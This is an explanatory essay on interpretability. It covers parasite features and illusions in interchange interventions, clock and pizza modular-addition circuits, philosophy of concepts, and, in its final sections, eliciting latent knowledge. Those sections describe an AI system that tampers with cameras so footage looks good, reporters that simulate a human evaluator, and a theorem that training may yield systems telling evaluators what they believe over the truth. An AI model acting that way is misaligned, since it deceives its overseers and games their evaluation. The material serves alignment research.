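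Researchers who use probes have faced the same problem for years and have proposed several remedies, such as control tasks, without agreeing on one. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they have no argument to support that impression. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they had also learned part of the task.

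### Parasite features

A year later, in *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues showed that linear maps can also make a network seem to have a concept it lacks. They start with an English language model that continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. No later part of the model uses this neuron, so adding it doesn't change the model's behaviour on any input.

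The absurd algorithm uses "is" after masculine subjects and "are" after feminine ones. The model plainly doesn't follow it. We can write an activation as two numbers, the value of the idle gender neuron and the value along the direction that controls the verb. If the second number is negative, the model uses "is", and if it is positive, the model uses "are". The activation might be (−1, −0.4) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, −0.4) for "The woman next to the counter", so the model uses "is" for both.

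A rotation by 45° lets researchers swap the sum of the two numbers while keeping their difference. The man's sum is −1.4 and his difference is −0.6, while the woman's sum is 0.6. Combining the woman's sum with the man's difference gives the activation (0, 0.6), and the model outputs "The man next to the counter are". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never used the gender neuron.

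Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which changes the output. The two directions are unrelated when the model runs normally.

Their theorem says when a linear map can do this. Let every activation score above D on the discriminative direction if its input belongs to one group, and below −D if it belongs to the other. Let S be the threshold on the steering direction, so that the model gives one output above S and the other below −S. The map reads the difference between source and base on the first direction, multiplies it by some factor k, and pushes the activation that far along the second. The push has to satisfy two requirements:

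- If source and base belong to different groups, they differ by more than 2D. The push must carry even the most extreme activation past the threshold, so 2D × k must be at least M + S, where M is the largest score on the steering direction.
- If they belong to the same group, they differ by at most W, the spread within a group. The push must not change the output, so W × k must be smaller than G, the smallest distance from any activation to a threshold.

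A suitable k exists if G/W is greater than (M + S)/(2D). Suppose gender scores lie between 0.9 and 1.1 in size, verb scores lie between −0.6 and −0.4, and the threshold is 0.1. Then G/W is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and (M + S)/(2D) is 0.7/1.8, or about 0.39, so any k between the two works. The two directions must also be distinct. These conditions seem easy to meet, because networks tend to keep different kinds of input well apart. A pure rotation can't amplify the push, so a second theorem has stricter conditions for rotations, but the example meets those too.

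### Adding seven for a carried one

The verb example is harmless because no researcher would propose that algorithm, but Sutter and colleagues also studied a plausible one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is very good at adding two-digit numbers, and an earlier benchmark suggested that the model might store whether to carry a one. If so, researchers should be able to take "no carry" from "The sum of 18 and 11 is" and put it into "The sum of 27 and 64 is", which would change the answer from 91 to 81.

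Earlier attempts to find this variable with rotations had failed. Sutter and colleagues added a linear transformation of just two dimensions after the rotation, and the swap worked in most cases. To test whether Llama used these two dimensions, they removed them from the activation. Llama's accuracy on the additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, give or take 0.13 points. So swapping the supposed carry could change the answer, but Llama hardly needed it to work the answer out. The evidence isn't conclusive, because other parts of a language model can sometimes make up for a missing one.

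In a second result, which is harder to dismiss, the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy each time. No method of addition adds 7 when there is a 1 to carry. If a network passes the test for that algorithm as readily as for the sensible one, passing is very weak evidence that it uses the sensible one.

### A picture of the difference

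To see what was happening, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points all over the plane formed by the two dimensions their map uses. They recorded the model's output at each point, then marked where the activations from ordinary sentences lie.

For a real feature, they used subject-verb agreement in a Pythia model. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the region of the surface that produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural ones. So the direction that separates singular sentences from plural ones can also be the one that changes the output.

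The parasites looked quite different. In the gender example, masculine and feminine sentences separated along one diagonal of the surface, and singular and plural outputs along the other. The ordinary sentences all lay in the middle, where moving them did not change the output. The carry in Llama produced the same pattern. A swap could push an activation out of this middle region, but the model's normal operation never did.

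The method depends on what we count as two unrelated directions. Sutter and colleagues say that unrelatedness is hard to define in a deep network, but they offer two signs of it, each of which they regard as good evidence but not a definition. The directions may concern things that are unrelated in the training data, as gender and number are, or they may not interact inside the model. The method is easier to apply to gender and number than to pairs like COLD ENOUGH and LOW READING, which are closely related in any data about a vaccine store.

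### The earlier argument about illusions

The idea of joining an idle direction to a useful one is older. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that copies its input. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs 0 times the first number plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third number carries the signal. The first is disconnected because it has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

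Suppose the base input is 5 and the source input is 12. If we swap only the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0), the activation changes from (5, 0, 5) to (8.5, 3.5, 5), and the output is 2 × 3.5 + 5 = 12. The output matches the source input, as it would if that direction carried the input, even though the swap leaves the third number unchanged.

They then found a real case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using a similar task of choosing the right name. Replacing the activation of one part of the model along a learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but replacing that part's entire activation strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the portion of the direction that later layers can't read, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

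Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that an early layer may store a real feature along a direction that later layers only partly read, so a match isn't false just because it uses the unread part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, quote Wu's group as seeing well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

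This reply is strong against the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues admit that if we rotate the network's axes, the supposedly false direction plays the role of the true one, so which direction is real depends on how we describe the layer. The reply is weaker against parasite features, which don't need an unread direction. Sutter and colleagues count the illusions as a special case of parasites, and base their own objection on the fact that the two directions are causally unrelated.

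Another problem is that more than one algorithm may pass the test. Sutter and colleagues report that Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025, and also found that one algorithm can match several different parts of the same network. Having several algorithms pass is sometimes harmless, as in the shapes experiment, where the two that passed were compatible. It is more serious if the algorithms predict different behavior in a new situation, because the test then gives no reason to prefer one prediction over another.

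### Safeguards and their gaps

Limiting researchers to rotations rules out the most far-fetched matches but not parasites. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the gender experiment on GPT-2 Medium, a rotation did about as well as the more flexible map, making the absurd verb roughly 12 times as likely relative to the other one. They leave open whether the rotations had found parasites there. The limit also hides any concept the network stores non-linearly. Researchers can at least report how the score changes as the map becomes more complicated, so readers can see whether a simple map would have been enough.

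Testing on new inputs is a good way to catch a map that has memorised its examples, as the new names did with the random Pythia model, but parasites survive this test. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made Llama's judgement of whether a review was positive depend on whether the review concerned food or entertainment. The test reviews used nouns and adjectives that were absent from the map's training data, but the swap still multiplied the odds of the intended judgement over the other by about 37. Llama distinguishes food from entertainment, so the idle half of the parasite works on new words too.

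Removing the feature tests whether the network needs it, as with the carry. However, a real feature can look unnecessary if the network has a backup. The test is also useless if the network doesn't perform the task, as with gender and verbs. Even when removal harms performance, it doesn't show which concept was removed. If removing a direction ruins the controller's cooling, the direction could represent either the temperature or the thermometer's reading.

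Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the learned swap with one that copies the whole activation at the same place. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on there. They prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. So swapping one part can have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest has the opposite effect. In the example with the man and the woman, swapping the sum raises the verb score by 1 and swapping the difference lowers it by 1. Swapping the whole activation leaves the score at −0.4, and the model still outputs "is".

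Their experiments suggest that the training method often causes this excess. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, a direction found by distributed alignment search moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The usual training rewards ever larger effects. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared.

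This comparison would have revealed the illusion in GPT-2 Small, but not the one in the tiny network, where the false direction and the whole activation both change the output to exactly 12. It measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is the right one. It is also hard to use when the activation holds several variables. In the vaccine store, copying the whole activation would transfer the state of the door along with the temperature.

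The most direct safeguard is to check, without any swap, that the input side and the output side are connected in normal running. In the pictures of the activation space, moments when the store is too warm should already lie in the region where the controller acts. But suppose the controller runs the compressor from a direction that tracks the thermometer, and also has an idle direction that tracks the real temperature, which it estimates from the door and the weather. On ordinary days the two rise and fall together, so the picture would look faithful and the researchers would label the idle direction COLD ENOUGH. To catch the mistake, they would need to include an hour when the store was at 11 °C and the thermometer was stuck at 5 °C. The activation for that hour would lie on the warm side of the idle direction, but in the region where the controller waits.

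## Different concepts that must apply to the same things

A stuck thermometer separates COLD ENOUGH from LOW READING because its reading can differ from the temperature. Some pairs of concepts can't be separated this way. TRIANGULAR applies to closed, straight-sided figures with three angles, and TRILATERAL applies to those with three sides. Each side of such a figure runs between two corners, and each corner joins two sides, so the figure always has as many corners as sides. The two concepts are therefore necessarily coextensive, meaning that no input could make one apply without the other.

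By Peacocke's test they are still different concepts, since swapping one for the other can make an uninformative thought informative. Nobody learns anything from "every triangular figure is triangular", but a child who has only counted corners could learn something from "every triangular figure is trilateral". The difference is greater between the concepts of a triangle with three equal sides and a triangle with three equal angles, because it takes a proof to show that they always apply to the same triangles.

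### Sober's two detectors

In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued against the modal theory, which holds that two properties are the same if, in every possible situation, exactly the same things have them. In his view, two such properties can be different, as well as our concepts of them. *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* (Marshall 2022) reconstructs and criticises his argument.

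Sober imagined a machine with two detectors in a row. The closure detector passes a piece of wire only if it forms a closed figure with straight sides. The angle detector passes straight-sided wires only if they have three angles between them, and it doesn't respond to the number of sides. On its own, the angle detector would pass a W-shaped wire, which has four straight pieces and three angles. If someone bent that wire until its ends met, it would have four angles and the detector would reject it. The detector would also pass three separate V-shaped wires, which have six straight pieces in total.

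The argument runs as follows:

1. A triangular wire goes through both detectors, and the machine outputs it.
2. The machine outputs the wire because it is triangular.
3. The machine does not output the wire because it is trilateral, since neither detector responds to the number of sides.
4. If two properties differ in what they cause, they are different properties.
5. So being triangular and being trilateral are different properties, and the modal theory is false.

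Marshall objects that premise 2 is unclear until we say when the wire's shape did the causing. Suppose the wire is in the closure detector at time t₁ and in the angle detector at t₂, and comes out at t₃.

If premise 2 is about t₂, Marshall thinks it is false. By then the wire has passed the closure detector, and only its three angles matter. Its being closed makes no more difference to the angle detector than its being blue would. So the machine outputs the wire because it has three angles, not because it is triangular.

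If premise 2 is about t₁, two facts about the wire together cause the output. It is closed and straight-sided, which gets it into the angle detector, and it has three angles, which is why it still has three at t₂. Marshall then applies the common principle that an effect has only one complete set of causes at any given time, unless independent processes converge on it, as when lightning and a match both set fire to a house. The two facts already make up a complete set. The combined fact that the wire is triangular adds nothing to them, so it isn't a cause, and premise 2 is false again.

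Some philosophers reject this principle, so Marshall also argues that nobody can justify premises 2 and 3 together. He considers two ways to rescue premise 2:

- Whenever two facts jointly cause something, their combination causes it too. This makes premise 2 true. But if the modal theory is right, the combination of "closed and straight-sided" with "three angles" is the very same fact as the wire's being trilateral, so premise 3 is false. Anyone who insists on premise 3 is assuming that the modal theory is wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.
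- An effect is caused by whatever it depends on. If the wire hadn't been triangular, the machine wouldn't have output it. But the same is true if it hadn't been trilateral, so premise 3 is false again.

Marshall expects other versions of the machine to fail too. One version uses circles, which we can define either by constant curvature or by having every point at the same distance from a centre. A machine could test for circles by turning a rod of fixed length inside a figure and checking that the tip always touches the edge. We could equally well describe this as measuring curvature or as measuring distance, so nothing shows that only one of these properties is the cause.

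This is a good reply to Sober, though it leaves open whether the modal theory is true. Marshall accepts Sober's account of how the machine works, including that the wire's being closed and its having three sides do not jointly cause the output. Even the modal theory counts having three angles and having three sides as different properties, since the W-shaped wire has three angles and four sides. The two properties coincide only for closed figures.

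### One property, two concepts

Marshall notes that someone could accept that a wire has three angles and deny that it has three sides, even if these are one fact about a closed figure. Many philosophers would say that the person thinks of the fact under two modes of presentation, as the Babylonians did with Venus. So the dispute about properties doesn't settle the one about concepts. By Peacocke's test, TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL are two concepts whether they are concepts of one property, as the modal theory implies, or of two, as Sober holds.

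Suppose researchers find a direction in a network whose activation is high for exactly the closed figures with three angles, and label it TRIANGULAR. If the network computes this activation by counting sides, the label names the wrong concept, though according to the modal theory it still names the right property. Testing the network on more closed figures won't reveal the mistake, because the figures with three angles are the same ones that have three sides, but examining how the network computes the activation might.

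### Testing the parts

An interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from one input to another, can create combinations of properties that no figure has. Suppose a network labels drawings of closed figures "triangle" or "other", and researchers have found one direction for the number of angles and another for the number of sides. They run the network on a triangle and replace the side count with the one from a square, so the later layers receive three angles and four sides. Then they try four angles and three sides.

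| What the output depends on | Three angles, four sides | Four angles, three sides |
|---|---|---|
| The number of angles | Triangle | Other |
| The number of sides | Other | Triangle |
| Both numbers having to be three | Other | Other |
| Either number being three | Triangle | Triangle |

Researchers need both swaps because a network that uses only the angle count and one that accepts either count give the same output after the swap that leaves three angles and four sides.

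Researchers can't find the two directions using closed figures alone, because every closed figure has as many angles as sides, so a probe for one count would also be a probe for the other. They would have to include open shapes such as W, which has three angles and four sides, and N, which has two angles and three sides. They might also find that the network holds a single number for both counts. In that case the network, like the machine with the rod, would give no reason to prefer one label over the other.

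Finally, a combination that no closed figure produces might make the network behave in a way it never normally does. Researchers could reduce this risk by starting from a drawing of a W, so that the two counts come from a real drawing. If the network has a separate state for whether a figure is closed, they could then switch only that state from "open" to "closed".

Recording activity inside a system can settle questions that observing its outputs can't. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small systems of noisy units. In one, the units feed back into each other, and in the other, the signal passes along a chain. When they respond, both give the same outputs with exactly the same probabilities, so no number of trials comparing inputs with outputs could distinguish them. But recording a single unit inside gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right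 system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes only about four trials to reach the same odds.

He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to track whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were 100% accurate. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network. Storing a concept in three units instead of two doesn't make it a different concept.

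### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-known case of networks that seem to compute the same thing in different ways involves modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add on a dial with 59 positions. The networks learned to answer all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions correctly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks used at least two different algorithms.

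Both algorithms first place the two numbers, a and b, on a circle. The clock algorithm adds their angles, as we do when we move an hour hand forward. The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two positions. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, 1 + 2 and 5 + 10 both make 3, and both midpoints lie on the line from 1:30 to 7:30. The network then only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right pair of slices in a pizza.

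We can see the difference in the scores the algorithms give each possible answer c. Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on a twelve-hour dial.

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the pizza score is also multiplied by a number that depends on how far apart a and b are. On the twelve-hour dial, this number is 0.97 for 1 + 2, 0.26 for 1 + 6 and 0 for 1 + 7. The positions 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm gives both pairs the same scores, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10.

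The networks compensated for this by using several circles with the numbers in a different order on each, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle were closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut one network down to a single circle, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4%. When they did the same to another network, which they identified as using the clock algorithm, its accuracy didn't depend on this difference.

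The algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its design. The clock algorithm must multiply the two inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, the step that lets one input change how the network processes another. When Zhong and colleagues weakened the attention, the networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm, which needs only absolute values.

### Whether the two algorithms are really different

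Later work has questioned this conclusion in two ways. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accept that the clock and pizza circuits differ in detail but argue that both carry out the same more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. On their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that the groups have in common. They compare the two circuits to the same search procedure written by two programmers using different data structures.

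Most of the same researchers then went further, concluding that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the clock and pizza networks from the 2023 study and examined groups of neurons instead of single ones. In the layer where the two should differ, a clock network's activations should form a ring and a pizza network's should fill a disc. Both formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, with almost no difference between those with and without ordinary attention.

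The result from the original networks is strong evidence that Zhong and colleagues overstated the difference. But two networks can have activations of the same shape in one layer and still process them differently afterwards. The shared disc doesn't explain why only one of the 2023 networks failed at particular differences between a and b when it had a single circle.

The paper on the abstract algorithm shows that the answer also depends on how much detail we include. The networks do the same thing if we describe them as narrowing down candidates, but no two separately trained networks would be the same if we described them by their weights. TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL raise the same problem, because "finds the closed figures with three corners or, equivalently, three sides" accurately describes both.

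### The case for counting them as one goal

In the vaccine store, "at or below 8 °C" and "at or below 46.4 °F" are necessarily equivalent, because 8 °C and 46.4 °F are the same temperature. They count as different concepts by Peacocke's test, because someone can learn that 8 °C is 46.4 °F. Suppose one controller aims to keep the store at or below 8 °C and another aims to keep it at or below 46.4 °F. Do the controllers have the same goal?

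According to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, they do. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents his theory as an improvement on Leonard Savage's earlier one, because it covers cases where an agent's actions affect how likely the different states of the world are. A controller is such a case, since running the compressor makes a cold store more likely. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition A is an average over the situations in which A is true:

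V(A) = Σ P(s | A) × u(s)

Here u(s) is how good situation s is for the agent, and P(s | A) is how probable s is if A is true. Suppose that if the store is at or below 8 °C, there is a 90% chance that the stock sells, worth 100, and a 10% chance that it doesn't, worth 20. The value of keeping the store at or below 8 °C is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. The value of keeping it at or below 46.4 °F is also 92, because the average is over the same situations. The two are equal for any probabilities and values of u(s).

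So the two controllers would rank all possible outcomes alike, and no choice between outcomes could show which description an agent had in mind. Choices can distinguish COLD ENOUGH from LOW READING, because the two only happen to coincide on ordinary days. For example, an agent can prefer a cold store with a faulty high reading to a warm store with a faulty low one.

### Agents that don't know the equivalence

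This argument assumes that an agent treats equivalent descriptions alike, and people often don't. Mahtani (2017) points out that someone can be confident that John likes Mary but unsure of a convoluted but logically equivalent claim. She thinks even rational people can have different degrees of belief in equivalent claims, and different preferences about them.

In her book *The Objects of Credence*, Mahtani argues that how confident someone is in a claim can depend on how the things it is about are described. In *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, Mahtani (2024) gives the example of Tom, who is confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubts that Eric Blair is one, because he doesn't know that they are the same man. She argues that descriptions matter in the same way for the states, outcomes and actions involved in an agent's choice. In *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto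 Principle*, Bovens (2024) thinks some of the puzzles she raises about deferring to other people's opinions have simpler solutions.

Suppose a language model controls the vaccine store using a thermometer marked only in Fahrenheit and wrongly believes that 8 °C is 50 °F. If its goal is to keep the store at or below 8 °C, it will let the temperature rise to 50 °F, which is 10 °C, and the vaccines will spoil. A model with the same mistaken belief and the goal of keeping the store at or below 46.4 °F will keep them safe.

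A defender of Jeffrey's theory could reply that the two models want the same thing and that the mistake is in the belief. This is a natural way to describe the case, but the theory can't easily describe the belief. If we identify a proposition with the situations in which it is true, "8 °C is 50 °F" and "2 + 2 = 5" are the same proposition, because neither is true in any situation. The theory would then treat them as the same belief, although only the first would lead a model to spoil the vaccines.

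Mahtani describes two kinds of solution. We could use only possible situations and explain the difference in some other way, or we could add impossible situations, such as one where 8 °C is 50 °F. She finds difficulties with every version she considers.

The philosopher Richard Bradley, discussing a different principle, remarked that there are "different possible ways of mapping language to a propositional framework" (quoted in Mahtani 2024, *Replies to commentators*). A defender of Jeffrey could therefore assign different propositions to the Celsius and Fahrenheit descriptions, but the theory would then no longer imply that the two goals are the same.

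### When a part fails

Even agents that treat the two descriptions as equivalent can behave differently after an internal fault. Suppose both controllers have a Celsius thermometer, and the one set to 46.4 °F multiplies each reading by 1.8 and adds 32. If a fault removes the 32, that controller will calculate 36 °F for a store at 20 °C and leave the compressor off, while the one set to 8 °C will run it. Similarly, a fault in counting angles would affect a triangle-sorting machine only if it sorted by counting angles.

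Ordinary tests may not reveal how a system will fail. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer networks that only multiply and add, and proved that almost any arrangement of activations in the middle layer can produce the same outputs. In one example, they chose weights that arranged those activations in the shape of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct. They also found that a network's activations must reflect the structure of its task if the network is to be robust to noise in its weights, but not if it only needs to be robust to noisy inputs. So testing a controller on noisy sensor readings may not show how it would respond to internal damage.

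But a difference in how two networks fail doesn't show that they use different concepts. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add on a dial with 31 positions. By changing how strongly training adjusted each neuron, they could make a network use about 254 of the 256 neurons in a layer instead of about 154. Their checks showed that both kinds of network used the same algorithm, with similar accuracy. The networks that used more neurons performed better when the researchers deleted neurons at random, but if that made two concepts different, hardly any two networks would share one.

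The Fahrenheit controller's fault also differs from the danger of aiming at a low reading, where the vaccines can spoil even if the controller succeeds. The missing 32 keeps the Fahrenheit controller from reaching its goal, and reaching it would have kept the vaccines safe.

### After further learning

Agents with equivalent goals may also learn differently. In the experiment with 31 positions, networks that had concentrated their work in fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast as the others, largely by using their spare neurons. The networks again shared the same algorithm, so the difference came from how they carried it out.

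A change in what the agent deals with is more serious for goals. Suppose one robot collects triangular frames, with three angles, and another collects trilateral ones, with three sides. Both have only handled closed frames, so they have always picked the same ones. The factory then starts making open frames, and engineers retrain both robots to ignore whether a frame is closed. The robot that counts angles will now collect frames shaped like a W, and the robot that counts sides will collect frames shaped like an N. Both would be natural extensions of the old goal. The owner's original instructions don't settle which robot is right, because she had no reason to choose between angles and sides when every frame was closed.

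## A state of affairs and its appearance

A triangular closed figure must also be trilateral, but a warm vaccine store can easily look cold. Three things usually occur together: the store is cold, the thermometer reads cold, and the inspector believes the store is cold. A network's goal could concern any one of them, but only the temperature keeps the vaccines usable.

### Eight combinations

Each of the three can be true or false, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

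| Is the store cold? | Does the thermometer read cold? | Does the inspector believe it is cold? | How this could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An ordinary day |
| Yes | Yes | No | The inspector sees a puddle and assumes that the cooling has failed |
| Yes | No | Yes | The thermometer has stuck at 12 °C, and the inspector has brought another one |
| Yes | No | No | The thermometer has stuck at 12 °C, and the inspector trusts it |
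| No | Yes | Yes | The thermometer has stuck at 5 °C, and the inspector trusts it |
| No | Yes | No | The thermometer has stuck at 5 °C, and the inspector has brought another one |
| No | No | Yes | The inspector looks at the wrong day's record |
| No | No | No | The compressor has broken down |

A concept could apply in any combination of the eight cases, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. Ordinary records consist almost entirely of ordinary days and breakdowns, so they settle only two of the cases and leave 2⁶ = 64 patterns that fit both. Three of the 64 are the simple concepts of a cold store, a low reading and a satisfied inspector. The others include "a cold store with a low reading" and "at least two of the three".

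Two extra cases are enough to tell the simple concepts apart. In the first, the thermometer sticks at 5 °C in a warm store and the inspector trusts it, so the reading is cold and the inspector believes the store is cold, but it isn't. In the second, the inspector has brought another thermometer and trusts that one instead, so only the stuck thermometer's reading is cold. Ruling out every other pattern takes all six missing cases.

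### Being cold and looking cold

In his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Wilfrid Sellars argued that we learn how things are before we learn how they look, though some philosophers have thought the reverse. He imagined a man who sells neckties in a shop that has just installed electric lighting. The man calls a blue tie green until a colleague takes him outside to see it in daylight. Later he learns to say, indoors, that the tie looks green. Sellars thought the man is then reporting an experience that would normally lead him to say the tie is green, but holding back from saying so. If that is right, nobody can have the concept LOOKS GREEN without already having the concept GREEN.

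For the vaccine store, this suggests a distinction within LOW READING. A network can respond to the number 5 without a concept of temperature, but it needs one to treat the number as a possibly misleading sign that the store is cold. Similarly, it can predict that the inspector will accept the stock without having any concept of what the inspector believes about the temperature. Sellars was writing about people who make and withhold claims, so his argument doesn't prove anything about a controller that does neither. But it is a reason not to assume that a network with a concept of the reading must also have one of the temperature.

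Psychologists have tested whether children make this distinction. Flavell, Flavell and Green (1983), in *Development of the appearance–reality distinction*, showed preschoolers a sponge that looked like a rock, let them discover what it was, and then asked what it looked like and what it really was. Moll and Tomasello (2011) report that most children between four and five answered both questions correctly, while the vast majority of three-year-olds said it was a sponge and looked like one. Chinese children of the same ages made similar errors, according to an abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Flavell, Green and Flavell (1986), in *Development of Knowledge About the Appearance-Reality Distinction*, found that many three-year-olds failed even the simplest versions and did not improve with teaching.

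*Developmental changes in young children's knowledge about the mind* explains that older children learn that an object can look like one thing and be another, while someone else believes it is a third. The appearance, reality and belief correspond to the reading, the temperature and the inspector's belief. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes an experiment that covered all three. In one task, children saw white milk in a glass with a red filter and said what colour it looked and what colour it really was. In another, they heard that Sam's puppy was in the kitchen but that Sam thought it was in the bathroom, and said where Sam would look. There were eight tasks and 16 children in each age group. One three-year-old, seven four-year-olds and twelve five-year-olds passed.

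The sponge test is a good template for testing networks because it uses an object whose appearance and reality differ and asks about both. For a language model running the store, the equivalent of the sponge is a warm room with a thermometer stuck at 5 °C. The language model also needs some evidence that something is wrong, such as an open door in a heatwave. Researchers could then ask it what the thermometer reads, how warm the store is and what the inspector will conclude. They should expect different mistakes from the children's, since the three-year-olds answered both questions with the reality, while a network trained on thermometer labels is more likely to report the appearance.

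Psychologists disagree about why young children fail the appearance-reality test. *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* reports a suggestion by Michael Siegal that the test's two questions sound so alike that children miss the difference. *Do children really confuse appearance and reality?* also questions whether the errors come from confusing appearance with reality. In *Three-year-olds understand appearance and reality*, Moll and Tomasello gave three-year-olds two objects, one genuine and one deceptive, and asked for "the real X" or "the one that looks like X". The children mostly chose correctly, but failed when they had to describe both the appearance and the identity of a single object. A network could likewise have both concepts and fail a test because it is badly worded.

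### Two kinds of reporter

A network may have information about a deception that the people relying on it lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

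If someone tampers with a camera, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the footage. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of extracting that information from the predictor. The obvious method is to attach a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

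Two very different reporters would get every training question right:

- A **direct translator** works out what the predictor's own states imply about the diamond, and reports that.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and reports that.

Suppose a store is warm but its thermometer is stuck on a cold reading. The translator would report that the store is warm if the network had registered this, and the simulator would report that it is cold. If the people who write the training answers make even a few mistakes, the simulator will score higher, because it copies the mistakes.

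Better training data helps up to a point. Christiano and colleagues suggest that someone could secretly tamper with the vault and then supply the correct answers. In our example, the engineer could hold the thermometer at 5 °C in a warm store and label that hour "too warm", whatever the inspector thought. A reporter that simulated the inspector would get that hour wrong. But one that simulated a more careful person, who checks for every trick a person might try, would still answer correctly. It would fail only when the deception depended on something no person understands. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that exploits an obscure fact about transistors.

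### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer that the system itself considers most probable. If Y is the thing in question and o is what the system observes, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every other possible answer ŷ,

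where P is the system's own probability. They give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the decision is honest but not truthful.

An evaluation simulator is a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator believes, like the human simulator. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

1. Training rewards the system when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
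2. The evaluator's best guess is right under all the conditions that occur in training.
3. The evaluator's best guess is wrong under some condition that doesn't occur in training.
4. The training method is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training, so it might produce any system that gives the best possible answers there.

The conclusion is that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A system could aim to be right about Y or to agree with the evaluator. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best for both goals. A system that pursues agreement perfectly under all conditions therefore gives the best possible answers in training, and by the fourth assumption, training might produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this system will give the evaluator's answer even though it has a better one.

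In the vaccine store, the evaluator is the inspector. If no thermometer sticks during training, the machine gets the same reward whether it uses "cold" to mean that the store is cold or that the inspector thinks so. No amount of perfect feedback from days when the thermometers work would change this.

Friedl and colleagues also consider an evaluator whose mistakes in training follow a pattern that the system can learn. They prove that, under some further technical conditions, every system that does as well as possible in training is a simulator. So adding days with a stuck thermometer to the training data makes the problem worse if the labels come from an inspector who trusts the thermometer.

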